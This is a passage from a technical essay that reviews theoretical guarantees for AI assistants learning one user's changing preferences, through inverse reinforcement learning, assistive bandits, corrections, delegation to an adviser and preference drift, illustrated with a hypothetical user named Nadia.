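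The prior comes from related tasks, which are other people in the same environment with different reward functions. For each person, the method adapts θ̄ to one trajectory and checks how well the result predicts many of that person's other trajectories. It picks the θ̄ that gives the most accurate predictions on average.

This prior behaves differently from a Bayesian one. In Bayesian inference the prior counts once, so enough evidence will outweigh it. Here the pull comes back with every observation. As a simplified case, replace the first term of the loss with the squared error (θ − z)²/2, where z is the value that fits Nadia. The total loss is then lowest at

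(z + λθ̄)/(1 + λ),

however many observations there are. If her best level of initiative is 1, the population's is 1.5 and λ is 1, the estimate stays at 1.25 forever. Liu and Zhu prove that in the full method, too, θ stays within a fixed distance of θ̄. They regard this as an advantage because it prevents overfitting when data are scarce. For an unusual user with a long record, it is a permanent bias towards other people. A smaller λ would reduce the bias, but their guarantee for learning the prior requires λ to exceed a bound that grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴.

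### The experiments

Liu and Zhu tested the method on three simulated robots that each had to hold a target speed, and on a simulated investor trading 30 real stocks at 2021 prices. The investor wanted profit but disliked buying stocks above a certain level of turbulence. The table gives the average reward that the learned policies earned over ten test cases at the end of the trajectory. Higher rewards are better. The "Hindsight" method had the complete trajectory from the start.

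| Task | MERIT-IRL | Without the prior | Without the completion | Hindsight | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah robot | −215 | −387 | −548 | −209 | −182 |
| Walker robot | −655 | −892 | −962 | −648 | −634 |
| Hopper robot | −477 | −670 | −691 | −456 | −422 |
| Investor | 387 | 257 | 192 | 390 | 403 |

MERIT-IRL came close to the expert's performance after about 400 of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah, 600 for Walker, 500 for Hopper, and 140 of 252 trading days for the investor. Without the prior, it needed more than 900 steps for HalfCheetah. In another experiment, a simulated gunman walked through a building to a target in 140 steps. A policy learned from the first 80 steps reached the same target every time.

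These results show that both the prior and the completion help, but the tests favored the prior. Every test case was close to the middle of the population, and none resembled an unusual user. The robots' target speeds ranged from 0 to 3 in the related tasks and from 1.5 to 2 in the tests. The investors' turbulence thresholds ranged from 30 to 60 in the related tasks and from 45 to 50 in the tests. The method also needs a way to simulate what would happen next, which is easy for a robot in a simulator but much harder for Nadia's working life.

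The scores measure how well the learned policy performs in the environment where the learner watched the expert. A learner that confused accuracy with personal contact would still get a perfect score. Liu and Zhu leave the question of whether the method finds the right reward function to future work.

A later method from *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates after each observed action. It represents the reward with a neural network and does not store whole trajectories, so it would suit an assistant that runs on a phone.

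### What the bounds promise over a lifetime

Liu and Zhu prove two bounds. If the reward is linear, the expected regret after T steps is O(log T), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times log T. For other reward functions, such as neural networks, finding the best θ in hindsight may be infeasible, so they bound *local regret* instead. At each step, this takes the average gradient of all the losses so far, evaluated at the current θ, and squares its length. The total over T steps is

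Σₜ ‖(1/(t + 1)) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θₜ)‖²,

with i running from 0 to t. They show that it is O(√T + log T + √T log T), which is slower than T.

A gradient of zero means that no small change to θ would improve the fit. A very different θ might still fit much better, so low local regret is a weaker result than low regret. But a stronger guarantee may be hard to get. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes convergence to such a stationary point as the strongest guarantee available without assuming convexity, which would ensure that any local optimum is also a global one.

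Both bounds are less reassuring for a long life than the slow growth of log T suggests, because every loss contains the factor γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, everything after step 500 carries 0.66% of the total weight. Step 500 comes after sixteen months if Nadia's record has one step a day, and after seventeen days if it has thirty.

The discount also makes the bounds easy to meet. In their proofs, Liu and Zhu assume or derive that log π_θ stays within a constant and that θ stays within a fixed distance of θ̄. The loss at step t is therefore at most Kγᵗ for some constant K, and the total loss over any number of steps is at most K/(1 − γ). So the regret stays below a constant even if the learner learns nothing. For example, if an assistant never moves from its prior, and its loss per observation before discounting is 0.5 higher than that of the best θ, then with γ = 0.99 its regret never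 exceeds 50, whether Nadia uses it for one year or fifty. Without the discount, its regret after T observations would be 0.5T.

The same is true of local regret. The gradient of the loss at step i is at most Gγⁱ for some constant G, so the average gradient at step t is at most G/((1 − γ)(t + 1)). The squares of these averages sum to less than 1.65·G²/(1 − γ)² for any T. An assistant that ignores Nadia from the first day meets both bounds, so meeting them is no evidence that an assistant has learned anything about her later life.

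One step in the proof for linear rewards does bound a total in which all observations count equally, but it assumes they are independent draws from a fixed mix of situations and actions. To apply this to a real trajectory, Liu and Zhu assume ergodicity, meaning here that the probabilities of a person's situations approach the fixed mix under any policy. They define the mix as a discounted average over the whole trajectory. With γ = 0.99, the first hundred steps make up 63% of that average, so the assumption requires Nadia's later days to resemble an average weighted mostly toward her earliest ones.

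The discount affects the algorithm as well as the proofs, because each update weights the newest action by γᵗ. Even if all of Nadia's days were independent, an endless record weighted this way would be only as informative as (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 199 equally weighted observations. If her promotion came at step 500, the first action after it would have 0.66% of the weight of the first action in the record, so the change would barely affect MERIT-IRL's estimate.

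Raising γ to 0.9999 would extend the useful record to about 20,000 observations. But the constant in front of log T grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so it would become 100 million times larger.

A better repair might be to split γ into two numbers, one for how much Nadia cares about the future when she acts and one for how much her later actions count as evidence. There is no reason these should be equal. Using one number for both is convenient because most of the terms in the gradient cancel, leaving the simple comparison between two lives. If all observations counted equally, the learner would have to estimate Nadia's future prospects from every situation in her record, which would be slower but not impossible.

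### Giving every day the same weight

Wu and colleagues remove the discount altogether. They assume that the person maximises the long-run average reward,

lim (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}] as T grows,

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The learner looks for a reward function under which the person's average behaviour and that of the best policy, again with a bonus for randomness, earn the same. In each round it runs its current policy, estimates how good each action is, improves the policy by one step, and adjusts the reward according to the difference between its own behaviour and the expert's. The expert's tenth year influences this difference as much as the first.

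The reward estimate provably gets within ε of a stationary point after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many steps. Some error persists if inaccuracies remain in the estimates of how good each action is.

In experiments on five simulated robots, their method did better than two earlier ones on four. On the humanoid robot it scored 7,379, against 7,137 for the expert and 3,580 for the better of the earlier methods. On a four-legged robot it scored 4,053 against 5,460. Unlike Liu and Zhu, they also compared the estimated rewards with the true ones. In two further environments, the error was smaller than for IQ-Learn, an earlier method that uses a discount. This comparison gives more direct evidence about the reward function, but only in environments where the learner had watched the expert.

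The result depends on a strong assumption about stability. Under every possible policy, the process must be ergodic, and every state must keep at least some minimum share of the person's time in the long run. A user who can become a parent violates this condition, because the days before the birth have a long-run share of zero. So does a user who can give up on the assistant for good. The condition also applies to terrible policies, so Nadia would have to keep returning to all her usual states even if the assistant rang her at three every morning. Wu and colleagues leave weaker forms of ergodicity to future work.

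The average is also an odd standard for a finite life. In the limit, any finite stretch of time contributes nothing to it, so ten bad years followed by endless good ones would count as perfect. With a discount, the early years instead get almost all the weight. It would make more sense for an assistant to weight evidence by its relevance to the next decision, which usually favours recent evidence. Methods for tracking changing rewards take this approach.

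### When the user is still finding out

All of these methods assume that the person already knows what she likes, but often she does not. Suppose the assistant can prepare Nadia's morning briefing in four formats, and she has never had a briefing before. Her first requests will be experiments, and the assistant would be wrong to treat them as settled preferences.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs. In each round of the assistive version, the user requests an option based on what she has experienced so far. The assistant sees her request and chooses which option to give her, which may not be the one she requested. She then experiences the result, but the assistant does not see it. Its only evidence is the sequence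 of her requests and its own past choices.

If the user does know what she likes, helping her is easy. Suppose she makes each request independently and asks for the best option more often than for any other. The assistant can simply provide whatever she has requested most often. Let μ\* and f\* be the average payoff of the best option and how often she requests it, and let μᵢ and fᵢ be the same for option i. The total expected regret, over any length of time, is then at most

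Σ (μ\* − μᵢ)/(√f\* − √fᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the inferior options. With two options that differ by 1 point, and a user who requests the better one 70% of the time, this is about 12 points in her whole life. At 55% it is about 200. In an ordinary bandit problem, where a learner has to discover the payoffs itself, regret must keep growing at least as fast as log T.

The same assistant can fail badly with a user who is still learning. Suppose Nadia knows that her old format is useful on half of all days. A new one would be useful on 70%, but she always requests the format with the best average so far. If her first try of the new format goes badly, which happens 30% of the time, its average is zero and she goes back to the old one. An assistant that follows her requests will never show her the new format again, and she will get 0.2 fewer useful briefings a day, on average, for as long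 as she uses the assistant. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant that provides the user's most frequent request can also get stuck this way, with an average loss per round that never shrinks to zero.

They also show that help can succeed if the user requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other, which is a fairly weak condition. The assistant provides her most frequent request on most days, but now and then tries each of the options regardless of what she asks for. It could try one format on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The tries never stop, but their share of all days shrinks towards zero, with 30 tries in the first 900 days and 100 in the first 10,000. Her averages become accurate and her requests come to favour the best format, so the assistant can learn from them which format to provide, and the average regret per day goes to zero.

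### Why a better learner can be harder to help

How much the assistant can achieve depends on how much the user's requests reveal. A user might follow the rule "win-stay, lose-shift". If today's briefing was useful, she asks for the same format tomorrow, and if not, she picks one of the others at random. On her own she does poorly, because one bad day makes her abandon even the best format. She therefore spends a fixed share of her life on inferior ones.

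But the assistant can tell from each request whether the last format was useful, because she asks for it again if it was and for a different one if it was not. It can therefore tally the results as if it had seen them itself, and choose formats by the best known method for bandit problems. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as any learner that sees the results directly.

A more careful learner takes her whole experience into account. After twenty useful briefings in one format, a bad one does not change her request, so the assistant does not find out about it. She does better alone, but she gives the assistant less to work with. Chan and colleagues make this precise with a lower bound. If the assistant is to pick a wrong option with probability at most f, then the requests so far must contain at least

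(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which of the N options is best. With four formats and f at 10%, this is 0.8 bits.

The same request can therefore mean different things. If Nadia knows her own tastes, her switch from the first format to the third shows that she prefers the third. But if she follows a win-stay, lose-shift rule, the switch shows only that the first format disappointed her yesterday, because she picked the third at random.

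To test how much this matters, Chan and colleagues trained assistants for simulated users with different learning rules. Each run had four options and 50 rounds, each ending in success or failure. The table shows how many extra successes the assistant brought, first when it was trained for the user's actual rule, and then when it was trained for a user who already knew the best option and only slipped occasionally.

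| How the simulated user chooses | Correct model of the user | Assumes the user already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| In proportion to the chance that each is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

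The win-stay, lose-shift user gained the most from help. Her regret with help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best strategy achieved alone. The near-optimal user did slightly worse with help. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, because an assistant can always avoid doing harm by copying the user's requests. Across a wider set of users, regret with help was lower for those whose first five requests contained more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

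The last column is the most relevant to IRL. Four of the five learning users did worse with an assistant that assumed they already knew what they liked than with no assistant. Mistaking one kind of learner for another often did harm too, but an assistant trained for the user in the third row helped all four users who had room to improve. Allowing for some learning seems much better than allowing for none, even if the assistant gets the details wrong.

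In a variant where the assistant first chooses whether to act or let the user act, the trained assistants tried the options for the user, then watched what she chose, and then stuck with their best guess. Assistants that assumed she already knew her preferences skipped trying the options.

All these users were simulated, and Chan and colleagues say that real people's learning strategies need study. Their model also assumes that the user's situation never changes, so a format that suits Nadia on Monday suits her equally well on the day of a budget meeting. It also leaves out conversation, though a real user can say whether a briefing was useful. In the model, this would help the assistant just as much as the user following win-stay, lose-shift.

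*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also does not assume that the person has finished learning. An observer estimates a reward function in real time while other agents are still moving towards higher rewards, and cannot choose what they try next. However, the observer watches a series of agents whose starting points come from a known distribution, while Nadia started only once.

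The assistive bandit fits a single history, since the user and the assistant have one continuous interaction that never restarts. But its guarantee depends on trying every option repeatedly, including the bad ones. This does little harm when choosing a briefing format, where the worst outcome is a wasted morning, but it is a poor way to decide whether to send a message that can't be taken back.

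## What can be guaranteed when the assistant acts and is corrected

An assistant can learn what its user wants without trying every option. It can do what it thinks she would do and let her correct it, or it can leave the decisions it is unsure about to her. Researchers have proved limits on how much the assistant can get wrong in both cases, but the proofs rest on assumptions about the user, several of which don't hold for Nadia.

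### Learning from surprises

Amin and colleagues study an assistant that acts for the same person in one task after another. Her reward in each task is R + θ, where R is specific to the task and known to the assistant, and θ is the same in every task and has to be learned. The assistant proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of her best policy by no more than a tolerance ε, she doesn't correct it. Otherwise it surprises her, and she demonstrates what she would have done.

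Suppose θ consists of two weights between −1 and 1, one for warmth and one for interruption. Nadia's true weights are 0.6 and −0.4, the assistant's first guess is 0 for both, and ε is 0.05. A reply to a colleague can be brief or warm, and the warm version loses 0.2 points for the time it takes. The assistant gives warmth no weight, so it writes the brief reply. For Nadia the warm reply is better by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points, so she rewrites the brief one.

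Next the assistant interrupts her to check a figure, because the added accuracy is worth 0.2 points. The interruption loses her 0.4 points, and she shows that she would have sent the answer unchecked. Then a visitor arrives while she is in a meeting. Calling her out of the meeting would add half a unit of warmth and half a unit of interruption. This would be worth 0.1 points to her, but the assistant's latest guess puts it slightly below zero.

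| Task | Assistant's choice | Nadia's choice | Weights cut away | New guess (warmth, interruption) | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a colleague | Brief | Warm | Warmth below 0 | 0.47, 0 | 77% |
| Uncertain figure | Ask her | Send it | Interruption above 0 | 0.47, −0.54 | 59% |
| Visitor | Leave her in the meeting | Call her out | Sum of the two below −0.07 | 0.73, −0.29 | 46% |

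The cuts work because the assistant always picks what is best according to its guess. Nadia's choice was therefore no better than the assistant's under the guess, but it was better under her true weights. The assistant can discard all weights that don't rate her choice higher, relative to its own, than the guess does. This cuts the region of possible weights in half along a line through the guess. The assistant then draws the smallest ellipse around the remaining half and takes its centre as the new guess.

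With d weights, each surprise multiplies the volume of the region by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume cannot fall below a fixed minimum, because no cut ever removes weights that all lie within ε/2 of the true ones. The number of surprises is therefore at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

or O(d² log(d/ε)), however many tasks there are. For Nadia's two weights this is 56. For twenty weights it is about 4,900, or more than thirteen years at one surprise a day. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can do better than Ω(d log(1/ε)), meaning at least a constant times d log(1/ε). For twenty weights that is closer to dozens of surprises than to thousands, so there may be room for a faster method.

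The proof requires θ to stay the same. If Nadia's promotion changed her warmth weight from 0.6 to −0.3, her new weights would already lie outside the ellipse that remains after the three surprises. A hasty correction can also exclude her true weights. Silence is safer because the algorithm infers nothing from it. If Nadia is too busy to object, the assistant may repeat the mistake, but its estimate gets no worse.

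She also has to recognise a bad proposal. Amin and colleagues suggest that a shortfall the person does not notice arguably should not count as a mistake. That seems right if the shortfall is in the tone of a reply, but not if the reply loses her a supplier three months later.

In practice Nadia would see one run of events, not a whole policy. For this case, Amin and colleagues have the person check each action and take over from the situation where the assistant went wrong, because she might never reach that situation if she restarted the task. One demonstration may be unrepresentative, so the assistant collects a batch before each cut. This raises the bound to roughly d²/ε² times a logarithm, and with ε = 0.05 the factor 1/ε² is 400.

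### Why varied tasks narrow down the reward

Infinitely many reward functions can fit the behaviour seen in one task. But Amin and colleagues prove that if two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task, they can differ only by a constant added to the reward in every situation, which never affects what the assistant should do.

Varied tasks help because they change how much task reward a person gives up by being warm, and that amount is known. When a warm reply loses no task reward, a person whose weight on warmth is 0.6 and a person whose weight is 1.2 make the same choice. When it loses 1 point, only the person with the higher weight still writes it. If the assistant could set the size of this loss, it could halve the range of possible weights with every choice, and five choices would locate one weight to within 0.05.

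Amin and colleagues show that O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations are enough for any number of weights if the assistant chooses the tasks. This is because each of their demonstrations shows what the person would do in every situation. Nadia makes one choice at a time, so twenty weights would take her about a hundred choices.

A personal assistant should not invent tasks to test its user, but the trade-offs between her values vary naturally from task to task. For example, being warm means giving up more of other things on a busy day than on a quiet one. If the tasks hardly vary, the assistant may never learn the weights she gives her values, but it will seldom surprise her because it can repeat what she showed it before. The risk of surprising her comes later, when an unfamiliar task arrives.

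The options within a task also have to vary in ways that separate the features. If every warm reply interrupted Nadia by the same amount as it added warmth, her choices would depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the pair 0.6 and −0.4 would look the same as 0.3 and −0.1. For a fixed set of options, Amin and colleagues measure this variation with a score called the spread, and the guaranteed error in θ is inversely proportional to it. The spread is zero when two features always vary together, as personal contact and accuracy did in Nadia's messages to her sister until the new model separated them.

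### A cap on the total shortfall

A limit on surprises does not count shortfalls smaller than ε. If an assistant falls 0.05 points short in each of 10,000 tasks for Nadia, it never surprises her, but she loses 500 points in total. Several results from 2026 limit the total shortfall instead.

The guarantees concern online inverse linear optimisation. In each round, the assistant recommends one of a set of options, each described by d attributes, and then sees which one the user picks. The user picks the option that maximises a fixed weighted sum of the attributes, and the assistant never learns how far its recommendation fell short. Earlier methods had bounds on the total shortfall that kept growing with the number of rounds or were exponentially large in d. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) gave a bound proportional to d for any number of rounds, but its method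 can be very slow to run. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) achieved the same rate with a fast method in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found their main result from a single prompt.

Their assistant keeps an estimate of the weights and a record of how much it has learned about each combination of attributes. After each correction it moves the estimate towards weights that favour the user's choice, taking long steps where it has little evidence and short steps where it has a lot. Let Dₜ be the distance from the estimate to the true weights, counted more heavily in well-explored directions. Let sₜ be the size of the correction on the same adjusted scale, and let rₜ be a number that is at least half the shortfall in round t. Cai and colleagues prove that

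Dₜ₊₁² ≤ Dₜ² − αrₜ + α²sₜ²,

where α is a fixed step size. Each shortfall therefore uses up some of the distance, and the last term gives some of it back. They also show that the sum of all the sₜ² stays below a fixed limit, even over infinitely many rounds. Since Dₜ² can't become negative, the total shortfall is finite too.

Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, improved the method by letting the assistant drop part of its record once its estimate has moved far from where it was when the assistant recorded that part. The total shortfall then stays below 13√d for any number of rounds, where d is the number of attributes. With twenty attributes, this limit is about 58, while a single recommendation can fall short by at most 2.

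No method can guarantee a total loss of lower order than √d. Suppose each of the first d rounds offers two opposite options that differ only in an attribute that has not come up before. Nothing in the record helps the assistant choose, so it is wrong half the time. If all the weights have size 1/√d, each error loses 2/√d in value, and the expected total loss is √d.

This guarantee can apply to real users because it doesn't require them to pick the best option. Nadia's choice only has to be at least as good as the recommendation by her own criterion, although the bound then measures how far the recommendation falls short of her choice. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) already modelled corrections as improvements in this way.

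But a finite total does not mean a finite number of corrections. Sakaue (2026) first reached the √d rate, with a much slower method, in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, and notes there that the result does not imply finitely many suboptimal recommendations. Nadia might correct smaller and smaller errors for the rest of her life. With the method of Amin and colleagues, the corrections stop, but small losses can continue.

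Some corrections will also be wrong. In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue (2026) prove a regret bound of O((C + 1)d log d), where C measures how much of the feedback is corrupted. The bound holds for certain structured sets of options, such as all ways of choosing five items from a list. It handles occasional mistakes, but not a lasting change in what Nadia wants. After such a change, every choice that reflects her new weights counts as corrupted relative to the old ones, so C keeps growing.

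### When one mistake cannot be undone

All these results assume that an error in one task leaves the later tasks intact. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example without this assumption, much like "Heaven or Hell". In one possible world, action a earns 1 point a day and action b leads to a trap where every day earns 0. In another, the two actions swap roles.

If the assistant first picks a with probability q, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − q in one world and q in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so every learner loses at least about half of all attainable reward on average in one of the two worlds, and its regret grows in proportion to T. The first move reveals which world the assistant is in, but by then it may already be in the trap. Kosoy adds that methods designed for worlds without traps eventually enter every trap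 they encounter, because they keep exploring.

Kosoy's remedy is to let the assistant hand a decision to an adviser. The adviser's action takes effect as if the assistant had chosen it, and the assistant sees what it was. In the example, one delegation is enough if the adviser knows which action is the trap. In general, the adviser must meet two conditions in every situation:

- The adviser never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run.
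- With probability greater than some ε, the adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run.

The adviser may therefore be mediocre but must not be dangerous. In a world without traps, someone who chooses at random qualifies as an adviser, so an assistant that always delegates to the adviser may do badly. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), which analyses learning from users' edits to drafts, makes an assumption like the second one, that the user has some chance of turning any draft into the best possible response.

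The assistant starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. At regular intervals it draws one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters a trap. If not, the assistant delegates to the adviser. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, because otherwise a very unlikely hypothesis could keep it delegating indefinitely.

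The proof measures how much information the assistant gains from delegating. The assistant delegates only when its hypotheses differ on what the adviser might do, so it learns something from seeing the adviser's action. Each delegation yields, on average, at least on the order of ηε of information. The assistant's initial uncertainty is at most ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε). A similar argument limits the assistant's losses while it finds out which hypothesis is true.

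Let H be the effective number of decisions ahead, which is 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. With a suitable η, the average shortfall per decision shrinks like H^(−1/4) and the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). If H is sixteen times as large, the average shortfall halves and the number of delegations only doubles.

However, the constants matter a great deal. One example assumes ten hypotheses, two actions, an adviser with ε = 10%, a value of 1 for the theorem's unspecified constant, and almost no loss from ordinary mistakes. The average shortfall can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The bound averaged over the ten hypotheses drops below 1 after about 2,800 decisions, or three months at thirty a day. A bound that holds under each hypothesis separately takes 28 million decisions, or about 2,500 years, to drop below 1.

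Kosoy's assistant also knows the reward function from the start, so it only has to learn what its actions lead to and how the adviser behaves. The theorem therefore addresses the danger of traps but not the learning of values.

The later method of Plaut and colleagues comes closer to Nadia's case because the assistant never sees rewards, only what a mentor does when it asks for help. It can also handle situations that never repeat exactly, as long as an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The assistant asks for help when it has not seen the mentor take its intended action in a similar enough situation. Its regret is measured against the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's assistant can eventually outperform its adviser.

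Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T, so the assistant needs to ask less and less often. But if n numbers describe each situation, the rate is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving constants aside, this gives about 1,000 questions in the first 10,000 decisions for n = 1 and about 6,600 for n = 10, so an assistant that described Nadia's situation with ten numbers would ask her about roughly two in three of those decisions.

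### Can a user be the adviser for years?

Nadia would have to avoid every irreversible mistake on the decisions she receives. If she makes such a mistake on one decision in a thousand, the chance that she makes at least one over 500 delegated decisions is 39%. She also can't protect the assistant from traps she doesn't see, such as a tax election she can make only once.

Kosoy's assistant could also repeat her lapses. Suppose she once forwards a confidential note in a hurry, and no harm comes of it. All hypotheses under which she would never do this in that situation now have probability zero, so the assistant would count the action as safe and could repeat it without asking.

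The theory also assumes that the adviser's behaviour depends only on the present situation. Nadia's behaviour depends on how tired she is and how many questions she has already had that day, and her promotion may change it for good. Finally, the theory requires her to make the decision herself. For two years her assistant has proposed actions and she has almost always said yes. If she approves out of habit, the assistant is in effect following its own advice.

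The role seems manageable if it is narrow. Most of what an assistant does can be undone, and most of what can't be undone falls into a few kinds of action, such as sending, paying and deleting. Nadia could reasonably take care over those for years, especially since delegations should become rarer as the assistant learns. She would find it much harder to take the same care over every choice of wording.

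### Settling one question with a few comparisons

Sometimes the assistant only needs to know which of several answers its user would like best. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called UserAlign, which generates a pool of answers, then asks the user to choose between two at a time. It assumes that she scores each answer by a weighted sum of d features, and that she picks the higher-scoring one more reliably when the gap between the scores is larger.

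After each choice, the method updates the set of weights that are still plausible. It then shows her the answer that looks best next to the rival that could beat it by the most. It stops when no rival could be better by more than ε. Pădurean and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final answer is within ε of the best one in the pool. They also prove an upper bound on the number of questions. For 20 answers, 64 features, 95% confidence and an ε of 0.5, on a scale where two answers differ by at most 3, the bound is more than ten million comparisons, before including its unspecified constant.

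The version they recommend therefore treats every choice as free of error. Each choice rules out all weights that disagree with it, as in repeated IRL, so the set of possible weights shrinks much faster. The theorems don't cover this version. One mistaken choice can rule out the true weights, and if the choices contradict each other and no weights remain, the method falls back on the best-fitting weights.

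UserAlign still worked well with real people. In a study with 960 participants, some chose according to their own tastes. After ten comparisons of answers to food questions, these participants preferred the answer UserAlign selected to the model's default 85.8% of the time. They preferred the selected answer 76.7% of the time when the comparisons used random pairs, and 43.8% of the time when the answer was picked at random. For images, after twenty comparisons, UserAlign's advantage over random pairs was only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

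Pădurean and colleagues justify the error-free assumption on the grounds that people usually have clear and stable preferences within a short session. That is plausible for the study's average session of seven and a half minutes, but not for two years. The method also starts afresh with every question, so Nadia's choice of dinner on Monday would not help it on Tuesday.

### What diversity among users adds

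A company can combine such choices from many people. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) assumes that all users score responses by the same hidden features but give them different weights. The company has to learn both the features and each user's weights. In each round, a random user with a random request chooses among a few responses. The company fits a model to all choices so far and favours the responses that the model scores highest for that user, without deliberate exploration.

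Kang's condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in the space of hidden features that could change which response is best. This holds if there is no direction to which all users are indifferent. If nobody cared who writes a message, for example, the company could not learn to represent that feature from anyone's choices. Kang proves that total regret stays below a constant forever if users are diverse in this sense. If they are not, every learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least as fast as log T.

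Two further assumptions weaken the second half of this result. Each user's best response must beat the next best by at least a fixed margin, and the set of possible models must be compact, which means roughly that it is bounded and includes its own limits. Diversity can fail only if some models give almost the same scores as the true model but recommend different responses. The margin assumption rules this out when the scores are everywhere within half the margin of the true ones. Compactness rules out the remaining case, in which scores get ever closer to the true ones on average but still differ noticeably somewhere.

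Under Kang's assumptions, diversity therefore seems to hold automatically, which would mean the log T result covers a case that cannot arise. Kang's theorem for stored data supports this, since it shows, without assuming diversity, that every model with substantially worse recommendations fits the data worse by at least a fixed amount. Diversity may still affect how large that amount is, and so how long learning takes.

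The main consequence for Nadia is that other people can teach the company which features of a message matter to anyone, but she has to supply her own weights. The theorem assumes that her requests are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that her weights never change. In Kang's simulation of ten users, regret levelled off within the first 200,000 choices, or 20,000 per user. At thirty choices a day, Nadia would need nearly two years to make that many. Each simulated user also had only a hundred situations, which kept recurring.

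### The guarantees compared

No result in the table allows preferences to change, and only the results by Kosoy and by Plaut and colleagues cover mistakes that the user cannot undo. The last row is the bound for MERIT-IRL, which only observes the user.

| Result | Feedback | May preferences change? | Must mistakes be reversible? | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Demonstration after each surprise | No | Yes | O(d² log(d/ε)) surprises |
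| Gupta and colleagues | User's choice after each recommendation | No | Yes | Total shortfall below 13√d |
| Kosoy | Adviser's action when the assistant delegates | No, and the assistant knows the reward function | No | Average shortfall O(H^(−1/4)), delegations O(H^(1/4)) |
| Plaut and colleagues | Mentor's action when the assistant asks | No | No | Regret and questions both grow more slowly than T |
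| Pădurean and colleagues | Choices between two answers | No | Yes | Within ε of the best answer in the pool, with probability 1 − δ |
| Kang | Choices by many users | No | Yes | Constant total regret if users are diverse |
| Liu and Zhu | User's own actions | No | Does not apply | O(log T), with most of the weight on early actions |

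## Tracking preferences that change

Most of these guarantees assume that Nadia's preferences stay the same, which is reasonable over a week but not over ten years. How quickly an assistant should stop relying on what it has learned depends on how fast people's preferences change, and there is little evidence about this for everyday preferences.

### How much people change

Li and colleagues ran their 13-week study because earlier research had followed broad personality traits over years but not recorded everyday preferences around specific events. The 160 participants gave 83,024 ratings in seven surveys, about two weeks apart. They rated the same 52 preferences every time, in addition to six tied to something new they planned to do in the next two weeks.

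The rate of large shifts given earlier, 17.5%, has a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. It counts movements of at least three points, and it depends heavily on that threshold:

| Smallest movement that counts | Events after which two to five of the six ratings moved that far |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Some of this movement must be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same ratings twice. Li and colleagues do not report how far ratings moved when no event took place. They left out delayed and cancelled events, which would have made a natural comparison.

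The table puts a rough limit on the noise. Suppose nobody's preferences changed and every rating contained the same amount of random error. An error with a standard deviation of 0.9 points would produce all of the 45.7% at the two-point threshold, but only about 4% at three points. If the amount of error is the same in every rating, noise explains no more than about a quarter of the large shifts.

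But some people answer more carefully than others. If a fifth of participants had ticked boxes at random, they alone would have produced a rate of about 15%. The surveys' attention checks make this unlikely, but milder carelessness could still explain part of the result. The released data would allow a comparison with cancelled events and with the 52 fixed preferences.

The sample was also unusual, since at least 159 of the 160 participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The 17.5% figure is therefore a first estimate for young adults about to do something new, not a rate of change for people in general.

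### Moods, tastes and values

The study compares ratings two weeks apart, so it counts a change even if it reverses a month later. The difference between a passing mood and a lasting change matters a great deal for an assistant.

If Nadia objects to every unrequested action while her father is in hospital, and stops objecting when he comes home, her objections came from a mood. If she starts to prefer written briefings to spoken ones and keeps preferring them, her taste has changed. If she decides to put her family before her work, one of her values has changed, and this will affect evening messages, business trips and the invitations she accepts.

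The assistant should treat old data differently for each of these changes. When a mood passes, the earlier record becomes accurate again, and an assistant that discarded it must start over. A changed taste makes one part of the record out of date, while a changed value affects many parts at once. But when a value changes, the assistant can use what it learns in one area, such as her refusing a business trip, to make better decisions in another, such as how to help with her evenings.

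Changes in a person's mood, tastes and values can look the same in the first few days. If the change lasts, it is a change in taste or values rather than mood. If it also appears in unrelated parts of her life, it is more likely to be a change in values. Both signs take time to observe.

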